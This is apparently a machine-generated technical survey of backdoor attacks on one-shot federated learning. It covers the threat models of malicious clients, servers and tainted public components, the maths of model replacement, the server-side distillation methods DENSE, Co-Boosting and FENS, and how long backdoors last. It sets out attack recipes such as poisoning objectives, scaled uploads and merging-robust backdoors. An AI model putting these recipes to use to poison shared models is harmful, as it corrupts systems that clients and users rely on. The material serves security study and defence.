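# Backdoor attacks on server-side training and ensemble aggregation in one-shot federated learning

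## Federated learning, backdoors and who might plant them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. These owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the trained copy to a central server, which merges the copies. In one-shot federated learning, each client uploads only once, and the server has to build the shared model from those uploads.

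A backdoor makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, while the model works normally otherwise. Federated learning is vulnerable to backdoors because the server cannot inspect the data clients used to produce their uploads. One-shot federated learning gives attackers more openings because the server does much of the training itself, using the clients' predictions, borrowed datasets or artificial inputs.

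### One round of federated averaging

The standard method dates from 2016, when McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced both the term "federated learning" and an algorithm called federated averaging. Suppose 100 phones take part. At the start of round $t$ the server picks ten of them at random and sends each the current model weights $w_t$. Every chosen phone runs a few passes of gradient descent on its own data, ends up with slightly different weights $w_{t+1}^k$, and sends those back. The server then takes a weighted average:

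$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$ and $n$ is the total over the participating clients, so a phone with 600 examples counts twice as much as one with 300. The server sends the new average to another ten phones chosen at random, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times. Some security researchers drop this weighting and count every client equally. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks, that this stops a malicious client from gaining influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

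Averaging the weights of separately trained neural networks does not always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images. The averaged model was bad when the two networks started from different random weights, but when both started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging therefore starts every participating client from the same weights in each round.

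### What changes with a single upload

Guha, Talwalkar and Smith (2019), in *One-Shot Federated Learning*, proposed cutting the exchange to one round, mainly to save communication. The server can still average the weights it receives, but the resulting model tends to be poor. McMahan and colleagues had already noted that one-shot averaging can, in the worst case, produce a model no better than one client's own, even for simple (convex) problems where all clients hold similar data. *FuseFL* (2024) describes one-round averaging as severely bad for deep networks.

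Guha and colleagues therefore kept the client models as an ensemble, averaged their predictions, and trained a single model to imitate the ensemble on public unlabelled data. Later server-side methods, such as DENSE, generate the data artificially. In all of these methods, clients send their models to the server only once. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) observe in their survey, *One-shot Federated Learning Methods*, that ordinary federated learning can fine-tune the shared model over later rounds, while a one-shot method must capture everything it needs in the first. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about security, that a single round limits how far the server can correct for unreliable clients.

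Much of the difficulty comes from label skew, which means that clients hold different mixes of classes. For example, one clinic sees mostly healthy patients and another mostly sick ones. Researchers usually simulate this by splitting a standard dataset among clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is small, most of each client's data comes from only a few classes. Dao and colleagues found values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in different backdoor papers, which makes those papers' results hard to compare. Skew also makes an attacker's model harder to spot, because honest models trained on very different data already differ widely.

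Combining predictions needs some vocabulary. For each input a classifier computes one raw score per class, and these unbounded scores are its logits, $z_c$. The softmax function turns them into a probability vector, whose entries are non-negative and sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Knowledge distillation trains a student model to reproduce such vectors from a teacher, which may be one model or a whole ensemble. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between teacher and student, averaged over a distillation set $D$:

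$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{c} p^{\text{teacher}}_c(x)\,\log\frac{p^{\text{teacher}}_c(x)}{p^{\text{student}}_c(x)}$$

The loss is zero when the two vectors agree on every input in $D$. The inputs need no labels, since the teacher's output takes their place. In federated versions, the teacher is often the average of the clients' logits, $\hat z(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i(x)$. Because the loss is summed only over $D$, an attacker can try to corrupt either the teacher's outputs or the inputs in $D$.

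### How a backdoor works

An attacker who plants a backdoor trains one model on two tasks at once:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(f_\theta(T(x)),\,t)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$. In the second, $T$ adds the trigger to an input and $t$ is the target class, the label the attacker wants. The number $\lambda$ balances the two tasks. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) states the same aim in terms of probabilities, with one sum over the attacker's poisoned examples and another over the clean ones, and uses cross-entropy for $\ell$. In practice, attackers often set the balance by choosing what share of the training data to poison. Xie and colleagues put the trigger on 5 of every 64 images in their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

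Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the classic small example in *BadNets*, using 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They added copies of training images with the pixel switched on and the label changed, then retrained an ordinary network that had been 99.5% accurate. They did this for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. On clean images, the error rate never rose more than 0.17 percentage points above the original network's. On images with the pixel, the retrained network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

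Researchers measure these two sides of an attack with clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. ASR is the share of triggered test inputs, excluding those already of the target class, that the model assigns to the target class. For example, a hypothetical test set has 10,000 digits, 1,000 of each kind, and the attacker's target is "5". If the backdoored model classifies 9,950 of the plain images correctly, its clean accuracy is 99.5%. The ASR is measured on the 9,000 images that aren't fives, with the corner pixel switched on. If the model classifies 8,991 of them as "5", the ASR is 99.9%. Testing the model only on ordinary digits would show its clean accuracy but not its ASR.

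The real fives are set aside because a clean model, unaffected by the pixel, would otherwise still score about 10%. This happened in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), where the target class was "bird" and a failed attack still scored 10% because a tenth of the images were birds.

A network can do both tasks because the trigger is easy to learn. In some of their digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed to respond almost only to the trigger. Triggers can also be physical objects. The same researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their backdoored network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used features that occur naturally, such as green paint on a car, so that the attacker doesn't need to modify the input.

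Untargeted poisoning is a cruder attack that lowers accuracy for everyone or stops training from converging. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes it as an attack on availability and a backdoor as an attack on integrity. An ordinary accuracy test exposes a model ruined by untargeted poisoning but not a backdoored one. Chen and colleagues, like many others, call untargeted poisoning a "Byzantine attack", but a Byzantine client is strictly one that may send anything, including a carefully made backdoor.

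### Who might plant one

The most studied attacker is a **malicious client**. In the threat model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, such a client controls its own training data, its training procedure and settings, and the final weights it submits. It can also change tactics from round to round, but not in one-shot learning, where each client uploads only once. It does not control how the server combines models or what honest clients do. It sees its own data and any model that the server sends out. Researchers make different assumptions about what else it knows. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that it knows which anomaly detector the server runs, while Dao and colleagues assume that it knows neither the aggregation rule nor the other clients.

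They also disagree about how many clients an attacker could plausibly control. Chen and colleagues criticise attacks that need 20% to 50% of all clients. In their example, the server draws ten of 100 clients at random each round, and an attacker must compromise 71 to have a 99% chance of controlling at least four in a given round. However, few servers are well defended. Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms in their survey list an aggregation rule designed to resist malicious uploads.

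An attack through a **tainted outside component** requires no malicious client. An honest server uses a pretrained model or public dataset that somebody has already poisoned. The attacker controls that component before training starts, but sees no client data, uploads or final model afterwards. This route matters for one-shot federated learning because many of its methods rely on outside models or data. Among the methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues, three need a public dataset, including the one by Guha and colleagues, and several more use pretrained image models. DENSE needs neither.

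Li, Wu and Wang (2023), in *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, tested this route in a multi-round system. Their server used a compromised language model to generate the public dataset, and every client trained on that dataset before training on its own clean data. On a sentiment-classification task with label-skewed data and 50 clients, the attack success rate averaged 86%, against 0.01% when a single malicious client attacked in the usual way. With five clients, the dataset attack was less successful than the single malicious client, at 64% against 74%. A single malicious client has much less influence among 50 clients than among five, whereas the compromised dataset reaches every client.

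The third attacker is a **malicious server**. It controls how the uploads become a shared model and can edit the result directly. It sees every upload, unless encryption hides them, but not the clients' raw data. *DABS* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that the server hardly needs that data. The server trained a very narrow sub-network to react to the trigger, using unrelated public images, then inserted it into the shared model every ten rounds. The attack success rate reached 100%, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. That experiment also used ordinary multi-round training, but a one-shot server has at least as much freedom, since it builds the final model by itself.

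### Two meanings of "one-shot"

A search for "one-shot" or "single-shot" backdoor attacks turns up many papers unrelated to one-shot federated learning. In most of them, the attacker acts once, or has one chance to act, during training that runs for many rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use "single-shot" for an attack in which the server selects one malicious client in one round. That client scales up its upload until it outweighs the honest ones, a technique called model replacement. In *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), the single-shot attackers finish in round 340 of training on CIFAR-10. For Xie and colleagues, a single-shot attack can span several rounds. On handwritten digits, their four attackers submit one poisoned update each, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. Sun and colleagues use "one-shot" for an attack in which a malicious server tampers with the model once, at the end of training.

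Results from these attacks do not carry over directly to one-shot federated learning. A single-shot attacker usually strikes when the shared model has almost converged, so that the honest updates are small and nearly cancel out. Liu, Hu and Shu (2022), in *Technical Report*, explain that the same attack is weaker early in training, when larger honest updates dilute it and later ones soon overwrite it. One-shot federated learning has no nearly converged shared model for the attacker to start from, and no later rounds of honest updates to wear the backdoor away. Many single-shot papers measure how well a backdoor survives those later rounds. In the digit experiment of Xie and colleagues, for example, a trigger split among four attackers still had an 89% success rate after 50 rounds, while the same trigger planted whole by one attacker had fallen to 21%.

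## Why a single upload moves the training to the server

A small network with one input and two hidden units shows why averaging the weights of separately trained models can fail. Each unit multiplies the input by its own weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. With weights of 1 and −1, the network computes the absolute value of its input, so 3 and −3 both give 3. With weights of −1 and 1, it computes the same function, because only the order of the units has changed. Averaging the two sets of weights gives 0 and 0, and a network with those weights outputs zero for every input. Averaging the two networks' outputs instead gives the correct absolute value for every input.

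The shared starting weights in federated averaging keep corresponding units roughly aligned, but the alignment weakens as clients train for longer on different data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *DENSE* with five clients holding label-skewed parts of CIFAR-10. One-round averaging reached its best accuracy, 34%, when each client made 40 passes over its data, and longer training made the average worse. After 400 passes, the averaged model was less accurate than any of the client models. This is a problem for one-shot learning, where clients have no later round in which to improve and so have good reason to train to completion.

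Stronger skew makes averaging close to useless. Allouah, Dhasade and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Ensembling in One-Shot Federated Learning*, split CIFAR-10 among 20 clients and tuned the number of local passes to favour averaging. The averaged model still reached 17.4% accuracy at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 10.4% at $\alpha = 0.01$. Random guessing would reach 10%.

Some researchers have tried to repair averaging, for instance by matching units with similar functions before merging them. In their survey, Liu and colleagues call these methods "parameter learning" and note that they do not handle clients with different network architectures. According to Allouah and colleagues, unit matching also loses accuracy on more complex models. The survey's other three families are knowledge distillation, generative models and ensembles, and many methods combine them. They mainly use the client models'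 outputs, or data that stands in for the clients' own, and most need substantial computation after the upload.

### The server's pipeline, from 2019 onwards

The server usually receives the models, forms an ensemble, obtains a distillation set and trains a student. This sequence goes back to *One-Shot Federated Learning*, in which Guha and colleagues used support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin.

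The server can choose among the models it receives. Guha and colleagues tried three selection rules: take the models with the best scores on their own devices' validation data, take those trained on the most data, or pick at random. On two of their three datasets, an ensemble of selected models did better than one containing every model. The server cannot check the validation scores or the amounts of training data that the first two rules rely on, because the data is private.

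To form the ensemble, the server adds up the clients' logits with a weight for each client:

$$\hat z(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k\, z_k(x)$$

Here $z_k(x)$ is the vector of logits from client $k$'s model and $N$ is the number of clients. Setting every $w_k$ to $1/N$ gives the plain average. Setting $w_k = n_k / \sum_j n_j$ weights clients by their number of training examples, as federated averaging does. FedKD, a later method, gives each client a separate weight for each class, equal to the client's share of all training examples of that class. Other methods don't add logits. *Calibrated One Round Federated Learning with Bayesian Inference in the Predictive Space* (2023) describes FedKT as taking a majority vote and ignoring clients that seem uncertain.

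The ensemble weights matter most under label skew. Suppose that client A has photographs of birds, while clients B and C have aeroplanes but no birds. For a photograph of a bird, A's model gives "bird" a logit of 6 and "aeroplane" 0. The other two models have learned no closer class than "aeroplane", so they give "bird" −2 and "aeroplane" 4. The plain average is 0.67 for "bird" and 2.67 for "aeroplane", so the ensemble is wrong. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the averages become 4.4 and 0.8, and the ensemble is right. But the same weights apply to every image, so they would reduce accuracy on classes that A's data lacks.

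A server could use the ensemble directly, but an ensemble of 20 networks takes 20 times the storage and computation of one. *FuseFL* gives this as the main reason for distilling the ensemble into a single network. Guha and colleagues distilled theirs on unlabelled "proxy" data, training the student to minimise the squared difference between its output and the ensemble's.

The researchers tested the approach on handwritten letters, tweets and sensor readings from smart glasses, with between 38 and 4,000 devices. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. On average, the ensembles improved on the devices' own models by 51.5% in relative terms and reached 90.1% of the score of a model trained on all the devices' pooled data. The student came close to the ensemble with fairly little proxy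 data. That result is probably optimistic, because the proxy data came from the devices' own validation sets, and a real public dataset would match the devices' data less well.

### DENSE: training a generator from the uploads

In fields such as medicine, a suitable public dataset may not exist. Zhang and colleagues designed DENSE to work without one. The server uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a vector of random noise $v$ into an artificial image $\hat x = G(v)$. It draws a random class label $y$ for each noise vector and trains $G$ with three losses.

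The classification loss is the cross-entropy between the ensemble's output and the random label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = \ell\big(\hat z(\hat x),\, y\big)$$

If the label is "dog", this loss falls as the ensemble becomes more confident that the image shows a dog. The server can easily bring the loss almost to zero, but the resulting images are not necessarily useful for training the student. With this loss alone, the student reached 53.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.2% when all three losses were used.

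The second loss uses information stored inside the uploaded models. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. Each such layer keeps a running mean and variance of those signals from training, so the upload carries a rough statistical summary of the client's private images. DENSE penalises synthetic images whose statistics differ from the stored ones:

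$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BN}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{l}\Big(\big\|\mu_l(\hat x)-\mu_{k,l}\big\| + \big\|\sigma^2_l(\hat x)-\sigma^2_{k,l}\big\|\Big)$$

Here $\mu_{k,l}$ and $\sigma^2_{k,l}$ are the mean and variance stored in layer $l$ of client $k$'s model, and $\mu_l(\hat x)$ and $\sigma^2_l(\hat x)$ are the corresponding values for a batch of synthetic images.

The disagreement loss favours images on which the student still differs from the ensemble:

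$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = -\,\omega\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat z(\hat x),\, s(\hat x)\big)$$

The student's logits are $s(\hat x)$, and $\omega$ is 1 if the ensemble and the student choose different classes and 0 if they agree. For example, an image counts toward the loss if the ensemble classifies it as a dog and the student classifies it as a cat. Because of the minus sign, training the generator to reduce this loss increases the disagreement. The images on which the two models disagree lie between their decision boundaries, where the student has the most to learn.

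The generator's total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{BN}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$, with $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ in the experiments. Removing the disagreement loss lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.0 percentage points, and removing the batch-normalisation loss lowered it by 1.1 points.

Training alternates between the generator and the student. In each epoch of the published algorithm, the server draws a batch of 128 noise vectors and labels and updates the generator 30 times. It then generates images from the same noise and updates the student on them, using the KL divergence from the ensemble's predictions as the loss. The experiments ran for 200 epochs. Alternating matters because the disagreement loss depends on the current student. Once the student has learned one kind of image, the generator's training shifts towards others.

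With five clients and $\alpha = 0.5$, DENSE reached 62.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 43.7% for one-round averaging. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the figures were 50.3% and 23.9%. DENSE's accuracy fell as the number of clients grew, reaching 43.3% with 100. The extra training on the server does not fully make up for the missing rounds. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for five rounds at $\alpha = 0.5$, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 76.0%.

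Two features that DENSE presents as strengths also affect security. The synthetic images look little like the clients' real ones, which helps privacy but makes it hard for a person to judge what the student is learning from them. DENSE also lets clients train however they like. Switching them to a loss designed for unbalanced classes raised accuracy at $\alpha = 0.1$ from 50.3% to 57.2%, but the same freedom lets a malicious client train on triggered images without violating the protocol.

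### Co-Boosting: harder images and learned weights

DENSE weights all clients equally. *Enhancing One-Shot Federated Learning Through Data and Ensemble Co-Boosting* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps DENSE's generator and student but improves the generated images and the client weights together.

The difficulty of a synthetic image is one minus the probability that the ensemble gives to its intended label. If the ensemble gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for an image meant to show a dog, the difficulty is 0.1. Multiplying the classification loss by this number makes hard images count for more in the generator's training. The server also keeps all the images it has generated. In every epoch, it shifts each one slightly in the direction that most changes a random combination of the ensemble's logits, so that the student cannot just fit a fixed set.

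The server then uses these images to adjust the client weights:

$$w \leftarrow \mathrm{Normalize}\Big(w - \mu\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_w \mathcal{L}_w\big)\Big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_w$ is the ensemble's cross-entropy on the synthetic images and their intended labels, and the normalisation keeps every weight between 0 and 1. Each update uses only the sign of the gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount $\mu$, which is 0.01 with ten clients. A client's weight rises if increasing it would reduce the loss.

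On CIFAR-10 with ten clients and $\alpha = 0.1$, Co-Boosting reached 57.1% accuracy, DENSE 47.8% and one-round averaging 27.5%. The plain ensemble scored 50.0%, so the DENSE student was close to its teacher and had little to gain from better images alone. Learning the ensemble's weights raised its accuracy to 59.9%. In a separate test at $\alpha = 0.05$, a student trained without any of the new components scored 39.7%. Harder images alone raised this to 44.4%, learned weights alone to 41.5%, and both together to 47.2%.

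However, the server has no independent check on the weights. It evaluates each client on images that the client models helped shape, using labels the server drew at random. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that weights learned from real data would still be better.

### FENS: keeping the client models

Allouah and colleagues took a different route with FENS. They kept all the client models and trained a small network, the aggregator, to combine their outputs. It takes the logits of every client model as a single long input:

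$$f(x) = W_2^{\top}\max\big(0,\; W_1^{\top}[z_1(x);\dots;z_N(x)]\big)$$

With 20 clients and ten classes, the input has 200 numbers. The CIFAR-10 network has 40 hidden units and 8,400 weights. Even a network this small can learn rules that a weighted sum cannot express, such as counting client A's "bird" score heavily only when A's other scores are low.

The aggregator needs labelled examples, which the clients hold. Each client therefore trains its own model on 90% of its data and keeps the other 10% for training the aggregator. The server compresses the client models to 8-bit numbers and sends all of them to every client. The clients then train the aggregator by ordinary federated learning, which takes 500 rounds on CIFAR-10, so FENS is one-shot only for the large client models. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that the extra rounds expose the aggregator to more attacks. A malicious client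 also receives a copy of every honest client's model. If the server has a small labelled dataset of its own, it can avoid both problems by training the aggregator alone.

The same study compared FENS with Co-Boosting and with FedAdam, a multi-round method that refines federated averaging with adaptive step sizes on the server. The results below are accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients.

| Method | $\alpha = 0.01$ | $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
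|---|---|---|---|
| One-round averaging | 10.4% | 13.6% | 17.4% |
| Plain ensemble | 15.7% | 39.6% | 48.4% |
| Co-Boosting | 25.0% | 41.3% | 58.2% |
| FENS | 44.2% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| FedAdam (multi-round) | 39.3% | 68.7% | 78.7% |

FENS required 3.8 to 4.3 times as much communication as Co-Boosting, and FedAdam required 10.9 to 22.1 times as much as FENS. Much of FENS's advantage over Co-Boosting probably comes from real labelled data, which Co-Boosting does not use after the upload. FENS also has to store all 20 models. Distilling them into one model on CIFAR-100 images lowered accuracy at $\alpha = 0.1$ from 75.6% to 71.6%.

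The ranking of the other one-shot methods changes with the dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, Co-Boosting's student scored slightly below the plain ensemble without distillation at all three levels of skew. FedKD, which distils on a public dataset, did much better than both. Allouah and colleagues left Co-Boosting out of their tests on medical data because they judged it too hard to train a good generator for those images.

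They also reported running times on a cluster with Nvidia V100 and A100 GPUs. Training the client models took up to 2.5 hours, depending on the dataset, and training the FENS aggregator took less than 30 minutes. Co-Boosting took up to 24 hours. These are upper limits from one group's hardware, but they suggest how much computation a generator-based method can leave to the server.

FENS's aggregator combines logits without using the image itself, whereas in a mixture of experts, a gating network uses each image to set the weight of each client model. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, a gate trained by the clients beat the small aggregator at $\alpha = 0.01$, with 49.9% against 44.2%, but lost at the two milder levels of skew. *Co-Boosting++* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies a mixture of experts to the generator-based approach. The server adjusts the mixture using its own hard synthetic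 images, so it needs no further help from clients. It can also train several students of different sizes at once, for devices with different computing power.

### Uploading something other than a classifier

In other methods, clients send material that lets the server build training data more directly. FedCVAE uses variational autoencoders, each made of an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that turns codes back into images. Each client trains one and uploads the decoder, along with the proportion of each class in the client's data. The server feeds random codes to the decoders and trains a classifier on the resulting images. In the comparison by Allouah and colleagues, FedCVAE needed the least communication, and skew barely affected its accuracy. It scored between 69.7% and 72.4% on photographs of house numbers, beating even FENS at $\alpha = 0.01$, but only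 29% to 32% on the more varied images of CIFAR-10.

FedSD2C clients upload a distilled version of their data. Liu and colleagues describe how each client selects a small representative subset, compresses it with a pretrained autoencoder and perturbs the result for privacy. The server uses the matching decoder to train the shared model. In FedDEO, clients send short descriptions fitted to their own images. The server uses these to guide a diffusion model, which generates images by turning noise into a picture step by step. Clients in other methods send statistics. In one method covered in *Federated Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025), each client picks the probability distribution that best fits its data from a fixed set. It then uploads the estimated parameters together with its model, and the server generates training images from them.

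*OFedED* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combines uploaded data with a generator. Clients first upload their models, and the server sends the ensemble back. Each client then creates a small set of artificial images whose average features in the client models match those of its real images, layer by layer and class by class. It uploads these images, and the server uses them to guide its generator and fine-tune the ensemble. *OFedED* reports gains of up to 9.17% on handwritten digits and 3.97% on CIFAR-10 over earlier one-shot methods. It counts the exchange as one round, but each client uploads twice, and a malicious client can study the ensemble before its second upload.

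| Method | What clients upload | What the server trains | Outside data or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues | Model | Student | Unlabelled proxy data |
| FedKD | Model and class counts | Student | Public dataset |
| DENSE | Model | Generator and student | None |
| Co-Boosting | Model | Generator, client weights and student | None |
| Co-Boosting++ | Model | Generator, mixture of experts and one or more students | None |
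| FENS | Model, then aggregator updates | Aggregator, jointly with clients | None; a small labelled dataset is optional |
| FedCVAE | Decoder and class proportions | Classifier, on decoded images | None |
| FedSD2C | Distilled data | Classifier, on decoded data | Pretrained autoencoder |
| FedDEO | Descriptions of local data | Classifier, on generated images | Pretrained diffusion model |
| OFedED | Model, then distilled images | Generator, ensemble and student | None |

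The entries for FedSD2C and FedDEO differ from the summary table by Liu and colleagues, which lists no additional data or models for either method. However, Liu and colleagues mention FedSD2C's pretrained autoencoder in their text, and Li, Luo and colleagues describe FedDEO's diffusion model as pretrained. The difference matters for security because someone outside the federation made these components.

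### Where untrusted material enters

In their survey, Amato, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards One-shot Federated Learning*, name protection against poisoned models as a challenge across the entire training pipeline. Untrusted material can enter the server's part of that pipeline in these places:

- The predictions of client models. They become part of the teacher's output, so a poisoned model can pull the ensemble towards the attacker's label.
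- Numbers that clients report about themselves, such as validation scores, dataset sizes and class counts. Depending on the method, these decide which models join the ensemble or how much weight they get.
- The internals of client models. DENSE trains its generator on gradients that pass through the uploaded models and on their stored batch-normalisation statistics, and a backdoored model may lead the generator to recreate something like the trigger.
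- The material used to learn how to combine clients. In Co-Boosting this is synthetic data shaped by the client models, and in FENS it is further updates from the clients.
- Decoders, distilled images, descriptions and distribution parameters. The server turns these into training data, so an attacker who uploads them has a more direct influence on what the final model learns.
- Public or proxy datasets. Whoever supplied them chose the inputs on which the student copies the teacher.
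- Pretrained autoencoders, diffusion models and feature extractors. Any of these may already contain a backdoor when the server obtains it.

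## What a single round changes for attackers and defenders

A malicious client in one-shot federated learning has only one chance to exploit these openings, and the server has only one set of uploads to check for an attack. In ordinary federated learning, both have hundreds of rounds.

### Model replacement

In model replacement, the attacker scales up its upload until the average equals the model it wants. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the server's update as

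$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\big)$$

Here $G^t$ is the shared model at round $t$, $L_i^{t+1}$ is the model that client $i$ sends back, $m$ is the number of clients in the round, $n$ is the total number of clients and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. Suppose client $m$ is malicious and wants the next shared model to be a backdoored model $X$. Setting $G^{t+1} = X$ and solving for its upload gives

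$$\tilde L_m^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{n}{\eta}\big(X - G^t\big) - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\big(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\big) \;\approx\; G^t + \frac{n}{\eta}\big(X - G^t\big)$$

The attacker cannot see the honest clients' uploads, so it leaves the sum that depends on them out of its calculation. That sum is close to zero once the shared model has nearly converged.

For example, suppose ten clients upload models and the server takes a plain average, so the scaling factor $n/\eta$ is 10. One weight in the shared model is 2.0, and the attacker wants it to be 2.3. The attacker uploads $2.0 + 10 \times 0.3 = 5.0$. If the nine honest clients average 2.0, the new weight is exactly 2.3. If they are still learning and average 2.5, the new weight is 2.75 instead of the 2.3 the attacker wanted.

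In one-shot learning, the attacker and the other clients have only the starting model in common, and honest training moves far from it. The attacker also cannot correct a bad guess at the scaling factor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that an attacker who doesn't know $n$ and $\eta$ can raise the factor a little each round and test the backdoor, but this takes several rounds. Their word-prediction model kept its accuracy when the factor was too large, but in the image experiments of *Beyond Traditional Threats*, very large factors destabilised the model and the attack success rate fell to 0%.

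Scaling also makes an upload stand out. Dao and colleagues tested a single-round scaled attack on a converged CIFAR-10 model. It succeeded 99.4% of the time under plain averaging, 0.8% of the time when the server discarded extreme values before averaging, and never when the server limited the size of each update. In *Curse or Redemption* (2021), scaling by 5 or 10 raised the success rate only slightly and reduced the model's accuracy.

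Researchers disagree about how realistic model replacement is, even with many rounds. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls it less realistic in practical systems, while *CARVY-FL* (2026) treats a backdoor combined with model replacement as its main threat. Model replacement matters less for one-shot methods that combine predictions, because their servers run each client model separately, and a model whose weights have moved ten times too far would probably classify badly.

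### Starting from a public model

Some one-shot systems could give the attacker a converged reference model anyway. If every client fine-tunes the same public pretrained model, the attacker has that model too. Model merging, which combines separately fine-tuned models without further training, is a close parallel:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

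Merging scales each contributor's changes to the pretrained weights by a coefficient, which is often 0.3 or one divided by the number of models. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) found that existing backdoor attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time after merging, because small coefficients shrink the changes that carry the backdoor. They then trained a backdoor to work whether the coefficient was small or large. It succeeded more than 90% of the time with a single malicious contributor, who had no control over the merging.

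These contributors fine-tuned image models for different tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and car models, whereas clients in federated learning usually share one task. But each contributor supplied one model in a single round, so the result suggests that limiting contributors to one upload does not protect a server that averages fine-tuned models.

### How long backdoors last in ordinary training

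The main advantage of one-shot learning for an attacker is that no honest rounds follow the attack. Researchers gauge this advantage by measuring how quickly honest rounds remove a backdoor in multi-round training. *Chameleon* (2023) measures a backdoor's lifespan from the round in which the attacker finishes poisoning. Dao and colleagues define lifespan as the number of rounds after that point for which the attack success rate stays above a threshold of 50%.

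In the tests, an attacker controlled 10% of clients for 300 rounds, and training then continued for another 300 rounds without attacks. The results below are for plain averaging on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. The maximum lifespan is 299.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: peak success | CIFAR-10: lifespan | FEMNIST: peak success | FEMNIST: lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
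| Fixed pattern | 70.5% | 263 | 67.9% | 48 |
| Pattern split among attackers | 46.1% | 0 | 0.3% | 0 |
| Unusual images (edge cases) | 50.5% | 0 | 94.0% | 198 |
| Optimised pattern (A3FL) | 98.2% | 299 | 61.6% | 40 |
| Optimised pattern (IBA) | 100.0% | 299 | 98.1% | 299 |

The split pattern's lifespan of zero does not show that honest training removed the backdoor, because the pattern never reached 50% on either dataset. Dao and colleagues found that a higher server learning rate let the attacker plant a fixed pattern faster, but also made the backdoor fade faster once the attack stopped.

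*Beyond Traditional Threats* measured how much a backdoor decayed after each attacker had submitted one scaled upload. After 120 more rounds, a trigger split among attackers still worked 70.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 64.6% on handwritten digits, but only 1.0% on traffic signs. The researchers then cut the trigger into four blocks and gave each of 14 attackers a different combination of one, two or three blocks. This raised the success rates to 79.5%, 99.5% and 57.8%, respectively.

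Backdoors last longer when honest training rarely changes the weights that carry them. In the word-prediction model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 94% of the weights represented individual words, and clients updated only the weights for words in their own data. A backdoor triggered by a rare sentence was therefore hard to overwrite. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) deliberately planted backdoors in weights that change little during training, and reported that this could double their durability. Dao and colleagues found that the benefit depended on whether the attackers shared a dataset. They also pointed out that the original experiments used the same poisoned data for training and testing.

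Newer attacks last even longer. With no defence in place, the *SPA* (2025) backdoor kept a success rate above 90% for more than 900 rounds after a 100-round attack. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attackers left after 400 rounds of training under the FLAME defence. The new attack's success rate stayed high afterwards, while the older attacks' success rates gradually fell.

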